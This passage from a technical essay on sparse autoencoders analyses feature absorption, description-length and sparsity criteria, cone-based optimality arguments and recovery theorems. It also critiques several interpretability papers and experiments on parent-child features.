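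Strokes are a sensible way to take digits apart, and minimising L0 alone would have favoured whole digits. But nobody knows the correct parts of a handwritten digit, so the experiment relies on the researchers' judgement that strokes are better. For a trained language-model SAE, they only estimated the size of its code.

*Sparse but Wrong* objects that description lengths are comparable only between SAEs with nearly equal reconstruction error, and changing L0 at a fixed width changes the error. So the method can compare combinations of width and L0, as it did on MNIST, but it can't select the best L0 for an SAE of a given width.

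### Composed latents in bits

Description length reduces the incentive for composition. Suppose features A and B are independent and each occurs on 20% of inputs. An SAE can use two latents, one for each feature, or three latents, for "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B". The three-latent code always has the lower L0, here 0.36 instead of 0.40.

The average number of bits needed to record whether a latent fires is its entropy, H(p) = −p·log₂ p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p), where p is the probability that it fires. The two separate latents need 2 × H(0.2) = 1.44 bits per input, and the three composed ones need 2 × H(0.16) + H(0.04) = 1.51 bits. The separate latents therefore need fewer bits, even though the composed ones have lower L0 and L1.

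At these frequencies, however, composed latents give a shorter description once the correlation between A and B exceeds about 0.3. Ayonrinde and colleagues consider this a useful rule for deciding when a combination should have its own latent. By this rule, separate latents would have been better in the earlier toy experiment where an SAE with spare latents merged two independent features, each present on 20% of inputs.

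### The parent and child in bits

Absorption is harder to prevent this way. With the toy model's frequencies, the parent's latent fires on 25% of inputs in the clean code and 20% in the fully absorbed code, while the child's latent fires on 5% in both.

If the sender codes each latent separately, the costs are

clean: H(0.25) + H(0.05) = 0.811 + 0.286 = 1.098 bits

absorbed: H(0.20) + H(0.05) = 0.722 + 0.286 = 1.008 bits

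Absorption still gives the shorter code when the latents are coded separately, but separate coding uses more bits than necessary because each latent helps predict the other. In the clean code, the sender needs to report whether the child is present only if the parent is, and a fifth of those inputs contain the child. This takes H(0.25) + 0.25 × H(0.2) = 0.992 bits. In the absorbed code, the sender can first report whether the child is present, then report whether the parent's latent is active only if the child is absent. This also takes H(0.05) + 0.95 × H(0.2105) = 0.992 bits.

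With the best possible coding, description length can't distinguish a clean SAE from an absorbed one, because both codes specify which of the same three cases holds: neither feature, the parent alone, or both. These cases have probabilities 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05, and the entropy of that distribution is 0.992 bits however the cases are labeled.

Ayonrinde and colleagues use a similar example, with "animal" as the parent and "bird" as the child, and instead find that the clean code is always shorter. But they code the child given the parent in the clean case and the two latents separately in the absorbed case. The table compares their method with the alternatives.

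| Way of counting | Clean | Absorbed |
|---|---|---|
| Each latent separately | 1.098 | 1.008 |
| Second latent given the first | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Comparison by Ayonrinde and colleagues | 0.992 | 1.008 |
| L0 × (B + log₂ D), with the GPT-2 numbers | 6.48 | 5.40 |

One could defend their comparison by allowing only one kind of shortcut, in which a child's latent can fire only if its parent's does. Only the clean code fits that rule. They suggest SAEs with such a tree structure because people can understand each tree as a unit. That may be a good reason to build them, but the preference for the clean code would then come from the rule, not from the number of bits.

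Their requirement that people be able to understand latents independently doesn't exclude absorption either, because any SAE with an ordinary linear decoder satisfies it by their definition. The requirement also leads them to measure each latent's complexity separately and add up the results, which is the way of counting that favours absorption here.

When latents are coded separately, the clean code can be shorter than the absorbed one if the parent is very common. If the parent occurs on 90% of inputs and the child on 10%, the clean code takes 0.94 bits and the absorbed one 1.19, because a latent that almost always fires takes nearly as few bits to describe as one that almost never fires. For a parent with frequency p and a child with frequency q, the clean code is shorter when 2p − q is greater than 1. The parent must then occur on more than half of all inputs, and few features in a sparse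 description are that common.

### Could the decoder or the strengths break the tie?

If the clean code doesn't save bits in describing which latents fire, it would have to save them elsewhere in the description. It doesn't save them in the decoder, because both codes have two latents and so need two decoder directions with the same number of entries. Once the receiver knows d1, describing d1 + d2 takes as many bits as describing d2. Counting the decoder's bits does penalise composed latents, which need more directions, but for an SAE of ordinary width the penalty per token is tiny.

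Absorption's effect on the bits needed for strengths depends on how those bits are counted. If each active latent's strength takes a fixed number of bits, absorption has another advantage because fewer latents fire. But the published procedure computes the entropy of each latent's rounded strengths, which penalises partial absorption.

In the toy experiment where the parent's strength varied, the parent's latent fired at around 1.00 when the parent occurred alone and around 0.22 when the child was also present. The sender therefore has to specify which range applies. The child's latent already carries that information, but the sender can't use it when coding each latent separately. This adds 0.25 × H(0.2) = 0.18 bits per input, so partial absorption takes 1.28 bits and the clean code takes 1.10, excluding the bits for the exact strength, which are the same for both.

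So the procedure ranks the clean code above partial absorption but below full absorption. Full absorption loses some accuracy when strengths vary, so a strict tolerance could exclude it. But the extra error in this example is only about 0.2% of the variance. The GPT-2 SAE above leaves 7% unexplained, and a tolerance set at 7% would admit full absorption.

Ayonrinde and colleagues use description length only to choose among already trained SAEs. They suggest adding entropy to the training loss, but they didn't train an SAE this way. Doing so might keep an SAE that starts out clean from moving toward absorption, even though the absorbed solution has a shorter description. L1 falls steadily during that move, whereas the bit count first rises from 1.10 to 1.28 and falls to 1.01 only when absorption is complete.

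### Description length with other units

Later work applies the same principle to units other than latents. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026) group decoder directions into blocks and limit the number of active blocks. An active block can use any combination of its directions. On DINOv3, a vision model, they found that blocks describe activations more compactly than an SAE's single directions, and that the concepts the blocks recover typically have two to four dimensions.

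On artificial data made from circles, spheres and similar shapes, three versions of the block method reconstructed between 93% and 97% of the variance of each shape from a single block, compared with about 53% for a TopK SAE. This supports using description length to choose the size of the unit, since reconstruction alone would favour ever larger blocks.

A block could also hold a parent and its child together. It would be active whenever the parent is present, on 25% of inputs, and the position within the block would show whether the child is present. Encoding this takes 0.992 bits, the same as the best code for two latents, and the block has no exceptions. But the sparsity penalty depends only on the length of the vector within the block, so rotating the directions inside it doesn't change the penalty. The method would find the plane that contains "starts with S" and "short" without identifying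 either direction.

Sharkey and others have since moved from activations to the network's weights. In episode 41 of the AXRP podcast (2025), Sharkey discusses a method that splits a network's parameters into components and minimises what its developers call "mechanistic description length". The weights contain information about how later layers use a layer's activations, which those activations alone do not.

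## Can the sparsest decomposition also be the most concept-aligned?

Counting bits couldn't separate a clean code from an absorbed one. L0 and L1 do separate them, and for some data they favour the clean code. To work out which data, we can ask for which joint distributions of features, and for which widths, the dictionary (the SAE's whole set of decoder directions) with the lowest sparsity penalty consists of the features' own directions.

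To simplify the calculation, we ignore the encoder and the training procedure. We assume that decoder directions have length 1 and that each input's code has the lowest sparsity penalty of all the nonnegative codes that reconstruct it exactly.

### Two features and two latents

With two features, every input has the form a·d1 + b·d2, where a and b are nonnegative. The inputs and their positive multiples form a wedge of the plane, called a cone. Two latents with nonnegative activations can reconstruct only the points between their own directions, so their cone must contain the data's cone to reconstruct every input.

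Latents that span a narrower cone give a lower L1. Suppose we turn the latent direction w1 inward to a new direction w1′, without cutting off any data. Then w1′ = α·w1 + β·w2 for some nonnegative α and β, and α + β is at least 1 because two sides of a triangle are together never shorter than the third. Where the new latent fires at strength z, the old latents needed a total activation of (α + β)·z to represent the same vector. Turning a latent inward therefore lowers the L1 of every input that uses it, until the latent reaches the edge of the data. The pair of latents with the lowest L1 lies on the two edges of the data's cone.

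The result is the same under L0. An input on an edge needs one latent if a latent points along that edge, and every other input needs two.

| When the features occur | Edges of the cone | Cheapest dictionary |
|---|---|---|
| Each sometimes alone | d1 and d2 | The two features |
| The child never alone | d1 and d1 + d2 | The parent and the joint direction |
| Always together | Only d1 + d2 | One latent for the sum |

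(The last two rows assume that every feature has strength 1 when present.)

The second row is full absorption. The first row is more surprising because the strength of the correlation makes no difference. Two features could occur together on 5% of inputs and each occur alone on only one input in a million, and the sparsest exact dictionary would still be the clean one.

When strengths vary, the second edge depends on how weak the parent can be relative to the child. If the parent is always at least δ times as strong as the child when both occur, the edge is d2 + δ·d1, and the child's latent supplies a share δ of the parent's direction. In the toy experiment where the parent's strength had a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of about 0.1, the trained SAE had δ = 0.78. If the strengths are normally distributed, only about 1.4% fall below that, so training came close to the edge. If the parent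 can be arbitrarily weak next to its child, the edge moves to d2, and the clean dictionary is the sparsest even in a strict hierarchy.

### More latents and more features

In the first row of the table, adding a third latent along d1 + d2 lowers the L1 of every input of fixed strength to the lower bound, so the three-latent dictionary with the lowest L1 includes the combination. In the second row, a third latent cannot reduce L1 further because the absorbed pair already reaches the bound.

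The first row extends to any number of features, provided that no feature's direction is a combination of the others, that the SAE has exactly one latent per feature, and that each feature sometimes occurs alone. Without the last condition, composed latents can be sparser. For example, suppose three features have perpendicular directions and exactly two are present on every input. The data then lie along d1 + d2, d1 + d3 and d2 + d3. Three latents for the pairs reconstruct every input with one active latent and an L1 of 1.41, while three latents for the individual features need two active latents and an L1 of 2. This happens even though the SAE has no spare latents and the features are negatively correlated.

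With four features and exactly two present, there is an exact tie. One dictionary has the four features. The other has four latents of the form

w1 = ½·(−d1 + d2 + d3 + d4)

and likewise for the rest. These also have length 1, and w1 + w2 = d3 + d4, so both dictionaries reconstruct every input with two latents at strength 1. In the second dictionary, each latent fires exactly when its feature is absent. Neither L0 nor L1 gives any reason to choose the first one.

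Sibling features can also limit absorption. Suppose a parent has two children that sometimes occur together, and their latents supply shares δ1 and δ2 of the parent's direction. When both children are present, the parent's latent must supply 1 − δ1 − δ2, which can't be negative, so the two shares can add up to at most 1 without reconstruction error. If up to ten children can be present at once, each can absorb at most a tenth of the parent on average.

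This limit doesn't apply to first letters, because each token is only one word, which is another reason to expect absorption to be unusually bad for spelling. A parent such as "about sport", whose children can appear in the same sentence, should be absorbed less by each child, at least in an SAE without spare latents for combinations of children.

### When reconstruction is only nearly exact

A real SAE doesn't have to reconstruct every input perfectly. If the child rarely occurs alone, the SAE can lower the sparsity penalty on the common inputs while reconstructing the rare ones less accurately. The table shows the best δ for λ = 0.01, with unit-length decoder directions and features of strength 1.

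| Times the child occurs with its parent, for each time alone | Best δ |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.05 |
| 50 | 0.22 |
| 100 | 0.42 |
| 150 | 0.72 |
| 171 or more | 1.00 |

As long as the child sometimes occurs alone, absorption disappears as the penalty λ approaches zero. But at any fixed λ, absorption is complete if the child occurs alone rarely enough, so "sometimes occurs alone" has to mean often enough relative to λ. With λ = 0.01, a child that occurs alone in one case in 200 is absorbed as completely as one that never does.

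This makes the earlier training run look odd. In that run, the child occurred alone 5% of the time, a ratio of 19 to 1, and the trained SAE had δ = 0.33. That value would be optimal only if λ were about 0.04, more than a thousand times the 0.00003 used in the main toy experiment. If the implementation averages the squared error over the 50 dimensions, the penalty is effectively 50 times heavier, but λ is still about 27 times too small.

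Training in that run probably hadn't reached the optimum. Only inputs with the child alone push training toward the clean solution, and those were rare. A heavier penalty probably isn't the explanation, because an L1 penalty of 0.04 would weaken a latent's activation from 1.00 to 0.98, but the reported activation of the parent's latent was 1.00.

This distinction helps with the disagreement over whether absorption is optimal or a failure of training. In a strict hierarchy with fixed strengths, absorption is optimal. If the child sometimes occurs alone, the optimum contains a predictable amount of absorption, and any more is a failure of training. Tang and colleagues' account of absorption as a poor solution in which training gets stuck could be right for this second kind of data. Most pairs of concepts in language are probably of this kind, though in many of them the child may occur alone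 too rarely to matter.

### What the general theorems assume

*Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a survey of open problems for mathematicians, presents two kinds of recovery theorem. The first kind assumes the dictionary is known and gives conditions for recovering the code. If the dictionary roughly preserves the length of every code with up to 2s active features, changing its squared length by a fraction less than 1/√2, then minimising the L1 norm exactly recovers every code with at most s active features. For random directions, the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to s·log(m/s), where m is the number of features.

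This theorem makes no assumption about which features occur together. If the decoder were fixed at the true directions and those directions met the theorem's condition, minimising L1 would find both the "starts with S" and "short" features on the token "short". Absorption arises only because an SAE also has to learn the directions.

The second kind of theorem covers that harder problem. If the codes are exactly sparse and the sets of active features are varied enough, the data determine the dictionary up to the order and scale of its directions, and a small amount of noise changes the result only slightly. Levine points out that network activations break these assumptions because their features co-occur. He poses the open problem of determining when every minimiser of an SAE's loss recovers the true directions, and when it instead merges directions that occur together. The answer should depend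 on how much the directions overlap, how sparse the codes are, how much data there is and how the features are correlated.

The case of a single parent and child is solved. Plascencia cites a result from Levine's accompanying research agenda, in which one latent represents the parent and another represents the joint direction. This result agrees with the cone argument. The proof assumes optimal codes for each input, which an SAE's one-step encoder may not be able to compute.

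Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, are more optimistic. They argue that interpretable features can be recovered in two steps, followed by a third that checks the result:

1. A network trained for classification represents the variables behind its data up to a linear transformation. This requires that different settings of the variables give different data, that all of them matter for the task, and that training finds the best solution.
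2. Because the variables are sparse, sparse coding can undo the transformation.
3. Since nobody knows the true variables, measures of interpretability have to stand in for them.

Part of the evidence for the first step comes from a vision model, in which the representations of an image of an elephant and an image of a pink ball add up to something close to the representation of an image of both. Across ten such examples, the effect was statistically significant in the model but not in the raw pixels.

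A strict hierarchy satisfies the first step and still goes wrong in the second. Let x1 and x2 be 1 or 0 depending on whether the parent and the child are present. Now define

y1 = x1 − x2 and y2 = x2

This is an invertible linear transformation, so the first step can't be used to distinguish the two descriptions. Because the child never occurs alone, y1 is never negative, and it means "parent without child". The second description is also sparser, since at most one of its variables is active at a time. The second step therefore selects the absorbed description, even though choosing the sparsest description was supposed to find the true one. Ruling this out would require an assumption about which variables can vary separately, and a strict hierarchy violates that assumption.

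### Whether a single latent could do the job

The failure might also lie in the encoder, if no latent could fire on all cases of a parent and on nothing else. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* gives exact conditions for this. The paper treats a concept as a set of inputs. One ReLU latent can separate a concept from everything else if and only if the convex hull of the concept's inputs doesn't touch the closed convex hull of the remaining inputs. (The convex hull of a set is the smallest region that contains it and has no dents or holes.)

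The condition holds for the parent and child because a straight line separates the inputs with the parent (d1 and d1 + d2) from those without it (0, and also d2 if the child sometimes occurs alone). But a straight line also separates "parent without child" from the other inputs. Both the clean latent and the absorbed one are therefore easy to express, and the sparsity penalty determines the choice between them.

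Several latents together can pick out concepts that no single latent can, if we count a concept as present only when all of them fire. One example is "exactly one of the two features", which is present at d1 and d2 and absent at 0 and d1 + d2. These two pairs of points have the same midpoint, so no single latent can separate them. Two latents can, if one excludes 0 and the other excludes d1 + d2.

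Combinations also need far fewer latents. A million concepts would need a million latents if each had its own, but only 1,414 if each were assigned a different single latent or pair of latents. This count doesn't show that training would find such latents. The paper's conditions also leave that open, because they concern only which latents could exist.

The paper's experiments suggest that SAE latents mostly don't match nested concepts. The researchers examined 36 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, using letters and longer prefixes as the nested concepts. For each prefix, they took the most selective latent that fired on at least 70% of its tokens. That latent closely matched the letter in only 5% of the cases checked. Of 58,104 nested pairs, such as words starting with "st" and words starting with S, only 0.8% had latents nested in the same way. In 39% of the pairs, one latent served for both concepts.

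As L0 rose, the probability that the parent's latent fired when the child's did increased from 0.41 to 0.91 and then to 0.99. The researchers describe this as a shift from absorption to proper nesting, and then to latents that respond to too many things. This suggests that an intermediate range of L0 is useful for some pairs, but so few pairs were nested overall that a single L0 probably wouldn't suit all of them.

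They also found a different mechanism in TopK SAEs. On the tokens the parent's latent missed, it usually had a positive score, but other latents scored higher and filled all the available places. In an L1 SAE, the absorbed parent's encoder subtracts the child.

### When only the general latent survives

All the optima so far reconstruct the data exactly or almost exactly. A heavy enough penalty can make it cheaper to discard information, as in the HiPACE threshold described earlier. Zhang and colleagues use "absorption" for the reverse of the usual sense, where a single family latent replaces the latents for k children once λ reaches α²k/(k − 1). (Here α is the length of each child's own part.)

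In their artificial data, the family direction never appears without a child. The edges of the cone are the children's directions, so by the cone argument the sparsest dictionary that reconstructs the data exactly has one latent per child. Absorption in the usual sense can't arise, because no input contains the family direction alone, which is when a general latent would be needed.

The threshold also rests on a restricted comparison. It assumes that an SAE with child latents fires all k of them. Such an SAE could instead fire only j of them, somewhat more strongly, and let them stand in for the others. The squared error that remains is

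α²·(k − j)(k + α²)/(j + α²)

With two children present and α² = 0.25, firing one child's latent leaves an error of 0.45. The family latent leaves 0.50, because it captures neither child's own part. Both use one active latent, so the family latent loses at every λ. The same holds for two children at any α. With more children, the correction is small:

| Children present | Published threshold (α² = 0.25) | Threshold if some child latents may stay silent |
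|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | None: the family latent never wins |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.389 |
| 4 | 0.333 | 0.337 |

The close agreement in the paper's artificial tests isn't evidence about this, because the tests compared only the same two options. Zhang and colleagues also consider dictionaries that contain the family direction along with some of the children's own parts, and find that such a mixture never improves on both pure options. Mixtures may still explain why trained TopK SAEs departed from the prediction in the four largest families, where the dictionaries kept a parent latent alongside some specific ones.

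They also hypothesize that nested training lowers the threshold to α², assuming the smallest group learns the family direction. With four children and α² = 0.25, the threshold would fall from 0.333 to 0.25. Nested training would then make an SAE drop specific latents more readily, even though it reduces absorption in the usual sense.

### The HiPACE test on a language model

Zhang and colleagues preregistered a test on a real model, Pythia-160M, using public TopK SAEs and 50 families of nouns from WordNet, a dictionary that arranges words by meaning. For each family, they measured how often its members had the same strongest latent. They expected this to happen less often in families with a higher predicted threshold, with a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the correlation was +0.41.

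Most of this came from family size, since members of a small family are more likely to share a latent by chance. The researchers then used the same 50 families to develop a new measure, which compares how well the SAE's decoder directions match the family as a whole with how well they match its individual members. They applied this measure, unchanged, to new families. The correlations, corrected for family size, were −0.61 at layer 6 (75 families) and −0.91 at layer 11 (41 families). They did not appear when members were assigned to families at random.

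The second result is credible because the researchers fixed the measure in advance, and it does show that decoder directions reflect real families of meanings. But it is a weak test of the threshold. The formula depends on the number of children present at once, and the researchers used the size of the family instead. They also compared families within SAEs that all had the same kind of fixed budget, so they never tested whether changing the sparsity makes a family switch from one code to the other. With family size held constant, the predicted threshold depends mainly on how far apart the members lie. Members that lie far apart might get their own latents in any reasonable SAE, whether or not the formula is right.

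Zhang and colleagues' intervention doesn't isolate the general latent either. Adding a family's parent direction to the model's activations raised the parent category's score by 0.052, and so did adding a child direction. They therefore claim an effect only for the family's directions taken together.

### Does training reach the cheapest dictionary?

So far the theory describes the best possible dictionary. Plascencia took his experiment from Levine's agenda, where it was meant to map when trained SAEs recover features and when they merge them. None of his SAEs recovered all the features, and none merged a pair.

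Each of the 256 features has a random direction in 64 dimensions, is present on one input in 32, and has a strength between 1 and 2. The SAEs use an L1 penalty and have no decoder bias and no procedure for reviving latents that stop firing. Recovery requires every feature to have its own latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.95.

The SAEs weren't close to passing. Across the 200 main runs, only 215 of 51,200 possible matches (0.42%) between a feature and a latent reached 0.95. Even at 0.90, fewer than 10 of the 256 features had a matching latent in most settings, and the best setting averaged 34. Yet the squared reconstruction error was at most about a thousandth of the squared size of the input.

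Increasing the width and adjusting the penalty both helped somewhat. In the one direct comparison at the same penalty, doubling the width from 256 to 512 latents raised the share of matched features from 0.1% to 3.6%. Of the five penalties, 0.003 gave the best-matched directions, with 23 features having a latent above 0.90.

### Why the codes were so dense

The one-step encoder may explain much of why these SAEs used so many more latents than there were features present. Even if an SAE's encoder and decoder both used the true directions, the other seven or eight present features would interfere with detecting any one feature, because random directions in 64 dimensions overlap. The interference is typically about 0.53, while the feature's strength is between 1 and 2.

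If each latent fires when its reading exceeds 1, about seven latents fire for absent features on an average input, and about a fifth of the eight present features fail to activate theirs. Lowering the threshold reduces these misses but adds false alarms, and raising it does the reverse. Better encoder directions can't help much, because linear readings of 256 independent, equally variable features from 64 dimensions can explain at most a quarter of the features' variance on average.

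Such mistakes add a lot to the loss. Missing one feature of strength 1.5 adds about 1.1, while the entire L1 penalty on the true code is only about 0.12, even at the largest λ that Plascencia tried. An SAE can reach a lower loss by firing many latents weakly so that their errors cancel, and the trained SAEs appear to have done this.

So in this setting the true dictionary probably doesn't give an SAE the lowest loss, whether or not it would with an ideal code. That would also explain why doubling the training changed nothing. Plascencia lists the encoder, the number of features, the finite data and the path of training as possible causes, but doesn't settle on one.

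By the same rough estimate, interference in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's larger benchmark is about 21% of a feature's typical strength, compared with 35% here. Their benchmark has far more features per dimension, but fewer of them are present at once per dimension. The lower interference may partly explain why their SAEs learned usable detectors and these didn't.

### What the missing merges can show

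The experiment had little chance of finding merged pairs, so their absence is only weak evidence against the theory. One reason is that a latent counts as merged only if it lies within 0.05 of some combination of two features. By the same measure, a latent can lie about 0.31 from a single feature's direction and still count as having recovered it. A latent that close to a combination of two features would usually not count as merged.

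Merging features would also have reduced the L1 very little. A nested child occurs only when both it and its parent are drawn, each with a probability of 1 in 32, so it appears on one input in 1,024. Even if every feature belonged to one of 128 pairs, and an ideal SAE absorbed the parent in every pair as far as exact reconstruction allows, the L1 would fall by only about 1.2%. The same calculation, which ignores overlaps between pairs, gives about 10% for the toy experiment that demonstrated absorption.

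This setup also confounds two explanations, as Plascencia acknowledges. Nesting a feature makes it both dependent on a parent and 32 times as rare, so either change could have explained a worse match with the true features. But the match hardly changed. The best settings matched 4.6% of the features without nesting and 4.5% when every feature was nested.

That comparison provides little evidence about whether nesting causes absorption, because the SAEs recovered almost no features even without nesting, so nesting could hardly lower recovery further. The smaller toy models, where training does recover independent features, remain better evidence on that question. The experiment is good evidence that an SAE can reconstruct its inputs almost perfectly while recovering almost none of the features, and that we can't assume a theorem about the best dictionary describes a trained SAE.
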